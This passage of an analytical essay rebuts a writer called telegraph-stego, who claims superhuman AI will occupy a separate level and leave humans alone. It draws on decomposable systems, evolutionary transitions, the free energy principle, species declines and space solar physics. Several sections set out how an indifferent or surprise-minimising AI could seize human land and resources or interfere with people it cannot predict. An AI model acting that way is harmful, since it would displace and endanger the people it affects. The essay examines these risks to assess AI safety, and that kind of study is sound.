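After 2,000 steps the two pairs' averages are about 50.5 and 49.5, though someone who watched only the first ten steps might reasonably conclude that the pairs had settled at different values and were independent. If the exchange between pairs is reduced from 0.1% to 0.01%, the difference takes about 3,465 steps to halve, but both pairs still end up at 50. Weak coupling delays each pair's influence on the other, but the pairs end up at different values only if the coupling is exactly zero.

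An advocate of separation could fairly reply that a long enough delay is as good as independence. *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* (Fisher and Ando, 1962) makes the related point that however close an approximation to full independence one wants, short of perfection, some non-zero coupling is weak enough to provide it. But the advocate first has to specify how close the approximation must be and how long it must last. In the example, the difference halves in 346 steps, which is longer than recorded history if a step takes a century but less than a year if it takes a day. A faster AI could fit more steps into a human lifetime, which would shorten the delay.

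### Small links to very large things

The two pairs in the example start at similar values. Suppose instead that pair A's average is one million and pair B's is still 20. After one step, pair B's average is about 1,020. The link is still 0.1%, but 0.1% of a very large value can be much larger than a small value. This case is more relevant because telegraph-stego expects AI to operate on the energy of stars.

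The influence can also run in only one direction. If pair A affects pair B but pair B has no effect on pair A, pair A's average stays at 80 and pair B's drifts up from 20 towards 80, with the gap halving about every 693 steps. Fisher and Ando consider unequal links like this, such as a set of arms races in which the weapons countries hold in one race depend partly on the weapons in another, without a comparably strong link back. Pair A behaves as it would if the two pairs were completely separate. Ants and tectonic plates are in much the same position. Ants have no noticeable effect on plates, but plate movements cause earthquakes and eruptions that destroy anthills. telegraph-stego is right that ants cannot control tectonics, but they would sometimes benefit greatly from being able to.

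A few strong links between groups can undermine their separation, even if most links are weak. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) shows that the accuracy of the approximation depends partly on the maximum degree of coupling between groups. Simon found an example in the economy, where most industries depend strongly on only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them and so does not fit neatly into any one group. A single shared market, such as electricity, could connect separate human and AI economies in the same way.

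Moving away does not necessarily weaken the links. Simon observes that in most physical and biological systems, things that interact strongly are close together, but that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over long distances. An AI in orbit that ran the world's payment systems would still be closely connected to everyone who used money, despite being hundreds of kilometres away.

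Fisher and Ando say that the theorems are strictly known to hold only for linear relations, in which half the cause has half the effect, though Fisher had by then extended the main results to at least one important class of nonlinear systems. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post about Simon's later work, also treats nonlinearity as a problem for near-decomposability. Survival is nonlinear. Most people can miss one meal without lasting harm, but missing sixty is more than sixty times as bad. A weak link that slowly reduced the food supply might seem harmless for a long time and then kill a great many people.

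### If AI is the next level, humans are its parts

Suppose telegraph-stego means composition after all, and superhuman AI is to humans as a body is to its cells. Humans would then be parts of the AI, and the useful evidence would be what has happened to the parts of earlier wholes.

Evolutionary biologists call the formation of such wholes major transitions. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry pointed out that in many of these transitions, things that could reproduce independently before can afterwards reproduce only as part of something larger. Examples include genes joining into chromosomes, simple cells combining into complex ones, and single cells forming multicellular bodies.

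In *The Oldest Currency*, telegraph-stego compares humans to mitochondria. Mitochondria have been very successful, but they lost much of their independence in the process. Their bacterial ancestors had full sets of genes, while human mitochondria have only 37 and depend on genes in the cell's nucleus for most of the proteins they need. Cells in a human body have also lost much of their independence, and the body closely regulates what they do. Many die in response to signals from other cells, and a cell that multiplies for its own benefit may become a cancer, which the immune system attacks.

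Some slime moulds are more loosely organised. They live as separate amoebae in the soil and gather into a single body only when food runs out. Most of them then become spores and can live alone again, but about a fifth die to form the stalk that holds the spores up. So the parts of a larger whole tend to lose their independence, but not always. Human societies are looser still, since an employee can resign from a company and carry on living.

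The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that humans and AI could begin a transition of this kind quite soon. Rainey thinks humans are very unlikely to form anything like an ant colony, in which most members never breed. A partnership between people and AI devices is easier to imagine. For natural selection to act on the partnership as a unit, partnerships have to differ in ways that affect how many children people have, and children's partnerships have to resemble their parents'. Genes already make children resemble their parents, and the AI half can be inherited if someone copies the algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's.

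Rainey doesn't think this requires new biology, because ecological structures and cultural practices can impose the necessary inheritance from outside. A custom of giving every baby a copy of the family's AI assistant might be enough to start. Selection would then favour whatever made the pair successful, including changes that left the human unable to manage without the device. However, selection on human genes takes many generations, so it could do little during a transition of a few decades. Rainey's AI is also a personal device that people pass to their children. If a superhuman AI made its own copies, their success would not be tied to that of humans in this way.

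Rainey returned to the subject in 2025, with Michael Hochberg, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, discusses work on whether cooperation, division of labour and aligned interests could eventually produce a new evolutionary individual from humans and AI. This work compares their increasingly close ties with the origins of chromosomes, complex cells and multicellular life. Shi adds that such an individual might need further organization to count as a single mind. If so, humans could lose their independence to a larger whole that had no unified mind and that nobody could negotiate with.

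Some researchers believe that humans joined a larger whole long ago. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a 2023 collection of papers, describes a model in which a closed group of people and its culture together form a kind of early organism. In this model, the transition began more than half a million years ago. The introduction also notes that it is hard to judge guesses about a higher level that may not exist or may only be beginning to emerge, a difficulty that also applies to guesses about AI.

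telegraph-stego seems to accept the idea of humans as parts in several places. *The Observer's Trap* lists what AI systems get from people at the moment, including data, feedback, capital, lobbying and data centres, and adds that people reliably supply all of it without any plan on the AI's side. *What Will Emerge* calls direct connections between brains and AI "an evolutionary transition". In *What To Do*, telegraph-stego offers humanity three possible futures, namely integration with AI, coexistence at different scales, and a stagnation in which people keep trying to control AI and fail. So merging and moving apart are alternatives there, whereas *The Observer's Trap* treats moving apart as what new levels simply do.

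A part can be safe because the whole needs it, as a body needs its heart and protects it. But this safety comes from being useful, which is the opposite of separation, and it may not last. In *The Oldest Currency*, telegraph-stego considers the objection that AI may learn to do the human half of the work better, and answers that humans would change their function, as horses did when engines became faster. Horses didn't disappear, as telegraph-stego says, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960.

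### If AI is only bigger or faster

The other reading of the proposal is that AI will be larger or faster than humans but will not consist of them. This avoids making humans into parts, but it also removes the only reason the idea of a level gave for expecting a stable relationship between humans and AI, because things of very different sizes and speeds interact all the time. A blue whale is around a hundred million times as heavy as the krill it eats. A forest fire can destroy in an afternoon trees that took a century to grow.

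Things of very different sizes sometimes stay apart, but they do so because their needs differ. A whale has no use for a single grain of sand, and perhaps an AI that ran on starlight would have no use for a field of wheat. Someone would still have to show that AI's needs will be that different from ours. Bardi's treeline argument is more promising in this respect, because it is about where solar panels pay for themselves and doesn't depend on whether humans and AI are on different levels.

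The pattern of speeds is also awkward for telegraph-stego. In the systems that Simon describes, wholes usually change more slowly than their parts. Molecules vibrate more slowly than the electrons inside them, and people generally believe that senior managers plan further ahead than their subordinates. If AI is faster than humans, it looks more like one of the parts. An AI spread across the solar system would probably be both fast and slow, since each of its computers could be very fast while a signal took hours to cross the system. As a whole, it might act more slowly than a government, while acting far faster than any human locally.

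### Free energy and predicting the next word

telegraph-stego has another argument for treating humans and AI alike. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, a living thing keeps itself going by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. A language model learns by minimising its errors in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. telegraph-stego concludes that both follow "one physical law".

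Variational free energy measures how well a system's guesses about the world fit what it observes. Let o be the observations and s their hidden causes, such as the tiger behind a rustling sound. The system has a model p of how causes and observations go together, and a current guess q about the causes. Its free energy is then:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The KL term measures how far the guess is from the best possible guess under the model. It is never negative, and is zero when the two are the same. The other term, −ln p(o), called surprisal, is large when the observations have low probability under the model. A system can therefore reduce its free energy by improving its guess or by making its observations less surprising.

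For a text with T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the language model's total loss is:

L = −Σ ln p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) = −ln p(x₁, …, x_T)

The sum adds the surprisal of each token given the ones before it. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, that token adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the loss. In practice developers usually average over tokens, which only changes the scale. The sum equals the surprisal of the whole text, so L is the same as the second term of F when the text is the observation. If the guess about hidden causes is perfect, or if there are no hidden causes to guess, F and L are equal. The link telegraph-stego draws between them is therefore mathematical and not just verbal.

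The differences are large, though. A standard language model has no separate guess q that training compares with the best possible one. It also can't choose its observations while it learns from a fixed collection of text, whereas an animal can act to make its observations less surprising, for instance by moving out of the cold. In Friston's theory, the states in which the animal can survive are the expected ones under its model, but the next-token loss has no term for the language model's survival. Many developers then train the model further with rewards, which is a different objective. When someone uses the model, its weights normally stay fixed, so it isn't minimising the loss.

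*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) goes further and argues that the formula would not make a digital system like a living one even if both used it. Kiefer says that random physical fluctuations help produce a living thing's behaviour, and that motivation depends on this. A digital computer suppresses such fluctuations so that its code runs reliably. Kiefer's account of motivation is controversial, and a program might do great harm without motivation in his sense. But he is right to distinguish a formula from the physics of what it describes. Variational free energy is calculated from probabilities and isn't measured in joules. A developer can reduce a model's loss without changing its electricity consumption, so minimising prediction errors doesn't by itself give an AI any tendency to seek the energy of stars.

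Even a perfect mathematical match would not show where humans and AI will live. After a change of variables, the equation for heat spreading along a metal bar also describes the price of a stock option under a standard financial model, but this does not imply that bars and options will stay separate. Things that work alike may be more likely to compete, as Bardi's trees and grasses do for light.

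Minimising surprise doesn't require an AI to keep its distance either. Kiefer mentions that a powerful predictor could take control of resources so that it receives only inputs that are easy to predict. People are quite hard to predict, so such a system might have a reason to interfere with them. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) uses a very general physical framework in which a system and its environment must interact weakly to count as separate. But the free energy principle, in this framework, drives the two towards perfect prediction and shared standards of measurement, and at that limit the distinction between them loses its physical meaning. This result is too abstract to support a forecast about humans and AI, but if it suggests anything about them, it suggests merging rather than separation.

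### Does physics predict a cascade?

telegraph-stego says that the growth of complexity will continue because it "follows from physics". In *What Will Emerge* the reason is that every system takes the minimum action needed to get from one state to another, and that each new level appears when the previous one has exhausted its capacity to transform the available energy. AI is supposed to be the next necessary step in using up differences in energy on the scale of planets and stars.

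In physics, the principle of least action is a different idea, used to derive the equations of motion. In simple mechanical problems, the action is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over time. The path an object actually takes between a given start and finish in a given time is one where small changes to the path make almost no difference to the action. The resulting equations contain no tendency towards greater complexity, and they apply equally well to a planet that repeats the same orbit for ever.

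The second law of thermodynamics is more relevant. Under this law, the total entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, does not decrease. Order can increase in one place if disorder increases enough elsewhere, and living things do this by taking in food or sunlight and giving off heat. The law therefore permits life and AI but does not require either. Venus, for example, receives almost twice as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth and has no known life.

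The best example for telegraph-stego is the step from diffusion to convection. When someone heats a thin layer of liquid gently from below, heat passes through it without any flow. Above a certain temperature difference, the liquid starts to circulate, often in a regular pattern, and carries heat much faster. It's natural to say that diffusion reached its limit and a new structure took over. Physicists can calculate this threshold from the liquid's properties, but no comparable calculation gives the point at which convection must turn into life or life into AI. With stronger heating, the liquid usually becomes turbulent next.

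Some researchers have proposed that systems far from equilibrium tend to produce entropy as fast as their circumstances allow. If this were a general law, it would support telegraph-stego's argument, but its scope is disputed, and it would still not identify AI as the next structure. The Sun will also run down without AI, since it burns its hydrogen at much the same rate whether or not anybody collects the light.

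Simon had a better explanation of why complex things are so often made of simpler ones. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts each. Tempus builds each watch as a single unit, which falls apart if he is interrupted. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins the groups ten at a time, so an interruption loses him little work. Simon estimated that if there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time they add a part, Tempus would need about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. An exact calculation gives about two thousand, which would still put Tempus out of business.

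Simon concluded that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms to build on. He explicitly said that information about stable forms, not free energy from the Sun, guides evolution. His argument explains why the complex things we find tend to have parts within parts, but it doesn't imply that another layer must appear. The layers it explains are wholes built from earlier things, so it doesn't support the idea of a new level that leaves the old ones behind.

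It also suggests asking whether AI can hold together by itself, which is a more useful question than whether AI is the next step in a cascade. A form has to do this before it can last independently, and today's AI does not, since people still mine the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres.

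## Do bacteria and ants show that levels leave each other alone?

telegraph-stego's main evidence that a new level leaves the old one in peace is that bacteria "didn't notice" the emergence of multicellular life. telegraph-stego adds that the appearance of humans is "not an event for bacteria". For most bacteria this is roughly true, but it is much less true of the bacteria that live near animals, and it is false of many larger creatures.

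### What changed for bacteria

Biologists often compare groups of organisms by the mass of carbon in their bodies. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimate that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, more than a thousand times the 0.06 billion tonnes in humans. The bacterial figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, but bacteria would outweigh people even if it were ten times too high. About 90% of bacterial mass is deep underground, mostly in water-bearing rock and below the seafloor, where populations take between several months and thousands of years to replace themselves and very little that animals do on the surface can affect them.

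Life changed much more for the remaining tenth. Plants and animals provided new places to live, such as roots, skin and guts. *Macroevolutionary constraints on global microbial diversity* says that a large part of bacterial diversity probably depends on hosts. The hosts also evolved defences. Many animals have cells that swallow bacteria, and vertebrates make antibodies that mark particular strains for destruction.

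Humans then changed the bacteria that live in them. Gillings, Paulsen and Tetu (2015), in *Ecology and Evolution of the Human Microbiota*, discuss fire, farming and processed food, but conclude that nothing has acted on these bacteria faster or more directly than antimicrobial drugs and disinfectants. A person who takes antibiotics may never regain their original variety of bacteria. *Functional host-specific adaptation of the intestinal microbiome in hominids* compared gut bacteria from various human populations with those of wild chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas, and found that people in highly developed countries have lost much of this variety, including some lineages that had lasted through long periods of ape evolution.

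Antibiotics also led bacteria to evolve resistance. A drug kills the susceptible cells, the resistant ones multiply, and many can pass their resistance genes to other bacteria. In 2023 one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in the World Health Organization's surveillance system was resistant to standard antibiotics, according to *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*. Between 2018 and 2023 resistance rose in more than 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that the system tracks. These figures are rough, since 48% of countries did not report in 2023 and about half of those that did lacked the means to produce reliable data. *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections* reports 1.14 million deaths directly attributable to resistance in 2021 and 4.71 million associated with it. Humans and bacteria are on different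 levels by almost any definition, yet they still harm each other and adapt to each other's defenses.

Lower levels can also affect higher ones. Bacteria that released oxygen as waste from photosynthesis changed the whole atmosphere, and animals now depend on that oxygen. But *Macroevolutionary constraints on global microbial diversity* says the change, which took about 400 million years, probably drove many lineages of microbes to extinction. The oxygen producers would have caused these extinctions through their waste alone, with no preference about what happened to other microbes.

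It is also unclear what "didn't notice" is supposed to show, because bacteria can't notice anything in the ordinary sense. A colony doesn't notice even when someone kills it with bleach. The claim that humans will be safe needs evidence that bacteria were not harmed, but many were.

### Ants and the land they live on

telegraph-stego's other comparison is between ants and tectonic plates, but a plate has no use for the ground under an anthill. A farmer does, and so might an AI that needed somewhere to put its solar panels. What humans have done to ants is therefore better evidence than what plates have done to them.

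Ants appear to be doing well overall. Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, combined 489 studies and estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, containing about 12 million tonnes of carbon. That is more carbon than in all wild birds and mammals combined, and about a fifth as much as in humanity. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, note that this is about 2.5 million ants per person. They think the true number is probably higher because the estimate leaves out most ants in the soil, but they also warn that researchers may have sampled undisturbed places too often, which would make the estimate too high.

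That second problem matters here because ants do much worse on some of the land that people use. *Trophic Change and Community Decline in Acrobat Ants After Rainforest Conversion* cites earlier research in which ant numbers fell by more than 75% when people replaced rainforest with oil palm, and by more than 80% when they replaced it with rubber. The study itself found that acrobat ants fell by more than 90% in oil palm and by up to 95% in rubber. However, *Riparian reserves within oil palm plantations* describes a count of nearly 31,000 ants at baits that found no significant difference in numbers between logged forest and oil palm, although the oil palm had fewer species. This may be because a few hardy species came to the baits in large numbers.

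Liu, Sarnat and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, looked much further back by sequencing museum specimens, since a population that grows or shrinks leaves traces in its DNA. They found that 79% of the ant species that live only in Fiji are in decline. The decline began after humans arrived about 3,000 years ago and accelerated in the past 300 years. Species that reached the islands recently are expanding. According to the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline*, the researchers can't identify the exact cause, but they suspect that introduced ants are partly responsible. The few native species that aren't declining tend to be those that tolerate farms and towns.

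The number of native ant species fell in Fiji and on oil palm plantations, although hardly anyone there wanted to reduce it. Most people are indifferent to these ants, which declined because people wanted the land or accidentally brought in other ants. The introduced ants have done very well without anyone caring about them, and perhaps humans could similarly live off the by-products of an AI economy. But those ants succeeded by living in the middle of human activity, so they are not an example of separation.

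### Wild mammals, apes and other humans

The analogy with bacteria and ants leaves out other mammals, the animals most like us. According to Bar-On and colleagues, livestock contain about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, humans 0.06 billion and wild mammals 0.007 billion, or about 60%, 36% and 4% of mammal biomass respectively.

Much of this change is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a later estimate by some of the same researchers, uses body weight instead of carbon. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Since then, the weight of wild mammals has more than halved, while that of humans and domesticated mammals has risen to about 1,100 million tonnes. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World’s Balance of Mammals* (2025) puts the wild share at around half in 1850 and roughly 5%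 in 2020.

The losses began much earlier. Bar-On and colleagues say that around half of the land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and that human activity contributed. They estimate that wild land mammals now have about a seventh of their former biomass. They acknowledge that the starting point for that comparison is uncertain, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who repeat such figures usually ignore the uncertainty.

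The total mass of mammals has risen about fourfold over the same period, so the Earth did not run out of room for mammals. People took more of that room for themselves and the animals they eat. In Kenya's rangelands, for example, the number of sheep and goats rose by 76% between 1977 and 2016, while 18 common wild species fell by an average of 68%, according to *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya*. Cattle numbers also fell, so livestock can't fully explain the decline in wildlife.

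Bardi also discusses other human species. He says that at least five human species were alive 50,000 years ago, including Neanderthals and Denisovans, and that only ours is left. He thinks our ancestors crowded the others out, rather than exterminating them, because the species needed so many of the same things. This explanation applies the competitive exclusion principle and may be right, but researchers still disagree about how much climate, disease and small populations contributed. There was also interbreeding, since many people carry some Neanderthal DNA. Still, if Bardi is right, human species with tools and fire disappeared without anyone intending it.

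Bardi contrasts the Neanderthals with chimpanzees and bonobos, which he says keep a "small foothold" in African forests because humans have no wish to live in trees. But people clear those forests for farms, timber and mines, and hunt in them. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists every great ape species except humans as endangered or critically endangered. Bardi is right that apes outlasted the Neanderthals, but a different way of life protects a species only if nobody has another use for the place where it lives.

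### How humans compare with the survivors

Bacteria and ants have several things in common that probably helped them, and humans share few of them.

Size is one difference between ants and humans. An average worker ant weighs about a milligram when dry, and small animals can live in gaps that larger ones overlook. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) estimate in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* that insects, spiders, mites and other land arthropods together still weigh about as much as humanity and its livestock. Most adult humans weigh more than 40 kilograms, which puts them in the weight range where land mammals lost about half their species.

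Large numbers also help, because a local disaster is less likely to reach everyone. Humans do fairly well here, with more than eight billion of us spread over every continent. That is extraordinary for a large mammal, though far fewer than the 20 quadrillion ants.

Fast reproduction lets a population recover from losses and adapt to new dangers. Some bacteria divide every twenty minutes in good conditions, which is one reason resistance spreads so quickly. Bacteria can survive without reproducing fast, since most bacterial mass is in those slow populations underground, but the bacteria that people attack rely on it heavily. A human generation takes more than twenty years. People make up for this by inventing things, which is much faster than waiting for new genes, but a superhuman AI would be better at inventing than they are.

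The bacteria in deep rock are safe mainly because nobody else wants their habitat. Humans mostly live on accessible land with fresh water and a tolerable climate, and the roads and power lines they build across it make it more useful to anyone else who needs a site.

Humans can also cause trouble for an AI. People ignore most bacteria but try hard to kill the ones that make them ill, and farmers exterminated wolves across much of Europe because wolves ate their sheep. An AI might ignore creatures that couldn't affect it, but humans can cut cables, launch missiles and build rival AIs. They would be harder to ignore than ants, at least while the AI had anything within their reach.

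### A kind can survive while its members die

The claim in telegraph-stego that bacteria have survived for four billion years is about bacteria as a kind. Someone who wipes a kitchen counter with disinfectant may kill millions of them without affecting whether the kind survives.

Counting extinctions can miss a large decline in wildlife, as it does for whales and seals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* estimates that the total weight of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, while only about 2% of marine mammal species have become extinct.

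The same fall among humans would leave about 2.5 billion people, roughly the population in 1950 and more than five and a half billion fewer than today. The species would be in no immediate danger of extinction, so by the standard of the bacteria analogy the separation of levels would have worked. A fall caused by lower birth rates over several centuries, as in the gradual decline Bardi has in mind, might involve no catastrophe, but the same fall within a decade would be the worst event in history. The analogy doesn't distinguish between these cases, and most people who ask whether humans will be safe mean themselves and their children as well as the species.

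Livestock make the difference even clearer. By total weight, cattle are among the most successful large mammals in history, but most live for a small part of their natural lifespan and die in a slaughterhouse.

### Arguing only from survivors

The examples are also drawn only from species that survived. If a thousand species lose land to a stronger newcomer and fifty survive, a biologist who later studies those fifty will find that they all coexist with the newcomer. She might conclude that weaker species are usually left alone, even though 95% of them died out. To estimate the chance of survival, she would have to start with the thousand species that were there when the newcomer arrived.

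Bacteria and ants come to mind as examples because they survived and are everywhere. Steller's sea cow, an enormous relative of the manatee, would give a different impression. European explorers first described it in 1741, and hunters had killed the last one within about thirty years.

Even among bacteria, most lineages that ever lived are now extinct, according to NASA's *The diversification of bacteria through time*. The finding comes from *Bacterial diversification through geological time* (Louca, Shih and colleagues, 2018), which reconstructed bacterial history from family trees covering up to 448,112 living lineages. The branching pattern in such a tree contains information about how often lineages split and died out.

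This doesn't show that larger organisms killed them, since lineages die out for many reasons. New lineages have also appeared slightly faster than old ones have disappeared. Berkeley Lab notes that bacteria seem to have escaped the mass extinctions that struck larger forms of life, so telegraph-stego is probably right that bacteria as a group were never in much danger from their successors. But it is a mistake to treat bacteria, the group with the best survival record, as typical of everything that has met a more powerful newcomer.

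Taking the record of large land mammals and giving humans a 50% chance would not fix this, because AI differs from a human hunter in too many ways and nobody knows which group of past cases is the right one. But there is no good reason to choose the group that makes the outcome look nearly certain.

### Refuges and reserves

Some weaker species do survive because the stronger party is elsewhere. Like the bacteria in deep rock, those of Cuatro Ciénegas, a basin of pools in the Mexican desert, are an example. *The lost world of Cuatro Ciénegas Basin, a relictual bacterial niche* reports several lineages of the common genus *Bacillus* that researchers have found nowhere else, many of which split off from their relatives very long ago. These bacteria lasted without anyone protecting them, which supports the idea that indifference can be harmless as long as the indifferent party has no use for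 the place. But that can change. Farms around Cuatro Ciénegas have drawn heavily on the basin's water, and some of its pools have dried up.

Other species survive because people decided that they should. The total weight of marine mammals has risen moderately in recent decades, partly because of an international ban on commercial whaling since the 1980s. In the Caatinga, a dry forest region of Brazil, *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* estimates that the total weight of medium and large mammals at a typical site has fallen by 77%, from about 390 kilograms to 90. The places with the most mammals left match the protected areas. Even on some oil palm plantations, the strips of forest that people leave along rivers have much the same ant species as logged forest.

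These cases are evidence for protection through care, since people wanted the animals to survive and gave up whale meat or farmland for them. They therefore support Bardi, whose speculative ending has benevolent AIs, and Schmidhuber, who expects AIs to be motivated to protect life. They don't support telegraph-stego's argument, because an indifferent AI would have no reason to set land aside for humans. The separation in a reserve is also one that people deliberately arranged. Not every animal in a reserve owes its life to protection, since governments often put reserves on remote or infertile land, where more wildlife might have survived anyway.

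## Why would AI leave Earth, and what happens before it does?

A weaker species can survive in a place that a stronger one has no use for. Advocates of separation expect Earth to become such a place for AI, because space has far more sunlight, plenty of metal and almost unlimited room to release waste heat. Most of the physics is sound, and it gives AI a good reason to expand into space. It gives AI a weaker reason to give up its sites on Earth, and very little reason to do so soon.

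### Sunlight and minerals

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a panel in space that faces the Sun receives about 1,361 watts per square metre. A panel lying flat on the equator would average about 430 even without air, because night takes up half the time and the light arrives at a slant for much of the day. With air and clouds, the average is between 250 and 300 in the best deserts and around 110 in Britain. So the panel in space gets roughly five times as much light as one in the best deserts and about twelve times as much as one in Britain.

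Bardi gives slightly different figures. He says the best sites on Earth average 200 watts per square metre "after all losses", which makes the ratio about seven. He then says the effective ratio is closer to ten or fifteen. But 200 is roughly the average for the Earth's whole surface, so it is too low for the best sites. It can't be the electrical output either, because an ordinary panel turns about a fifth of the light into electricity and would produce only about 55 watts per square metre in a desert. He doesn't explain the ten or fifteen, which would be about right for a cloudy northern country. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors, claims "more than five times" the energy per unit area. The company has an interest in a high number, but this one is reasonable.

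Bardi also says that the light in space is continuous, and telegraph-stego repeats Elon Musk's claim that solar power in orbit needs no batteries. Both depend on the orbit, because most satellites near the Earth pass through its shadow. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, an engineering study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts the time in sunlight at anywhere from 60% to 98%. If a satellite is in sunlight for a fraction f of each orbit, and its batteries return a fraction b of the energy that goes into them, its panels have to produce this many times the power it uses:

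1 + (1 − f) / (f × b)

With batteries that return 90% of the energy put into them, the result is 1.02 in the sunniest orbits and 1.74 in the darkest. A badly chosen orbit therefore loses much of the advantage over a desert.

The total supply of energy is a stronger reason to leave Earth than its intensity. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, so telegraph-stego underestimates the difference when it says that the Sun is five orders of magnitude more powerful than the Earth as an energy source. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would eventually have to look beyond the Earth.

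It could find metals there too. Bardi mentions the silicon and aluminium in lunar soil and the iron and nickel in asteroids. He grants that the Earth has richer ores, because geology has concentrated them, but says that lifting them out of the Earth's gravity takes a lot of energy. It takes less than he suggests. Raising one kilogram to low orbit takes at least 33 million joules, compared with about 3 million to get it off the Moon. On Turyshev's figures, a kilogram of orbital data centre uses about 25 watts, or 33 million joules in about fifteen days. Even if a rocket needs twenty times the minimum, the panels could supply the energy for their own launch within a year. Launches are expensive today because of the rockets rather than the energy, and an AI that built better rockets would have no strong reason to ignore the Earth's ores.

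Metal and strong sunlight are also not always in the same place. The middle of the asteroid belt, where Schmidhuber expected trillions of robot factories, is about 2.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Because sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, a panel there would receive about 190 watts per square metre, less than the average in the Sahara. The factories would have to build very large mirrors or carry the metal closer to the Sun.

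### Heat and Landauer's limit

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. If AI on Earth ran on nuclear fusion and used as much power as 1% of the sunlight the Earth intercepts, its waste heat would average about 3.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, nearly as much as the extra warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, because much of the light they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. Computers in space can radiate their heat away from the Earth, which may be the best long-term reason for putting them there.

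telegraph-stego mentions another physical limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it sets it to 0 whatever it was before. This reduces two possible states to one, so the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, and the heat needed for this is proportional to their temperature.

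At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of empty space far from any star, it is about 110 times lower. A computer there could in principle erase far more bits with the same energy, which might attract an advanced AI. telegraph-stego slightly misstates the limit by applying it to every operation. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. The limit is also almost irrelevant to where to put a data centre today, because current chips use many thousands of times the minimum.

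The difficulty is that a cold object loses heat very slowly. A data centre on the ground passes its heat to air or water. In a vacuum, the heat has to leave as infrared light from a radiator, and the power that a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Imagine a computer that works exactly at Landauer's limit and has a perfect radiator. Each square metre emits σT⁴ watts, where σ is a constant, so the number of bits it can erase per second for each square metre is:

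σT⁴ / (kT ln 2) = σT³ / (k ln 2)

At half the temperature, the computer can erase twice as many bits per joule, but it needs eight times as much radiator area to work at the same speed. At a tenth of the temperature, it needs a thousand times as much. A black sphere in sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun settles at around 5 °C, so to stay this cold the computer would have to be in the shade or far from the Sun, where there is less solar energy to collect.

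For near-future hardware, Turyshev calculates that a good radiator at 77 °C emits about 650 watts per square metre, so a megawatt needs 1,500 square metres. Because the Sun, the Earth and the satellite's other equipment add heat, Turyshev allows 2,500 square metres of radiator for a megawatt of computers, along with about 5,600 square metres of solar panels. Raising the radiator to 112 °C would shrink it by almost a third. But chips fail if they get too hot, and heat doesn't flow from a cooler chip to a hotter radiator unless the satellite uses energy to pump it. Bardi says that this problem and radiation damage to electronics both need careful engineering.

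### Does the treeline hold?

Bardi bases his treeline, the boundary between AI and humans, on where solar panels work poorly. In tropical wet forests, clouds cut the light by 40 to 60 percent, and humidity damages the equipment. Above about 60 degrees of latitude, the Sun is low and there is snow. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the Earth's ice-free land is bad for panels and decent for humans, but gives no source or calculation.

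A place can be bad for solar panels without making them useless, unlike land above the treeline, where trees cannot grow. A panel in Britain still produces about 40% as much electricity as one in the Sahara. It generates as much energy as was used to make it within a year or two, and then works for decades. Germany is not very sunny, but it has installed more than 100 gigawatts of solar panels because people there wanted electricity.

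Bardi agrees that an AI could cover these places, but adds that minerals are limited, so it would put its panels where they produce the most power. He also says that panels are mostly silicon and aluminium, two of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. Scarcer materials such as silver and copper could limit production for a time, though manufacturers already look for substitutes when one gets expensive.

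Costs provide a better version of the treeline than scarcity does. Let C be what it costs to install and run a panel over its lifetime, including launch or land, and let Y be the energy it yields. An AI that wanted the cheapest energy would build in orbit whenever:

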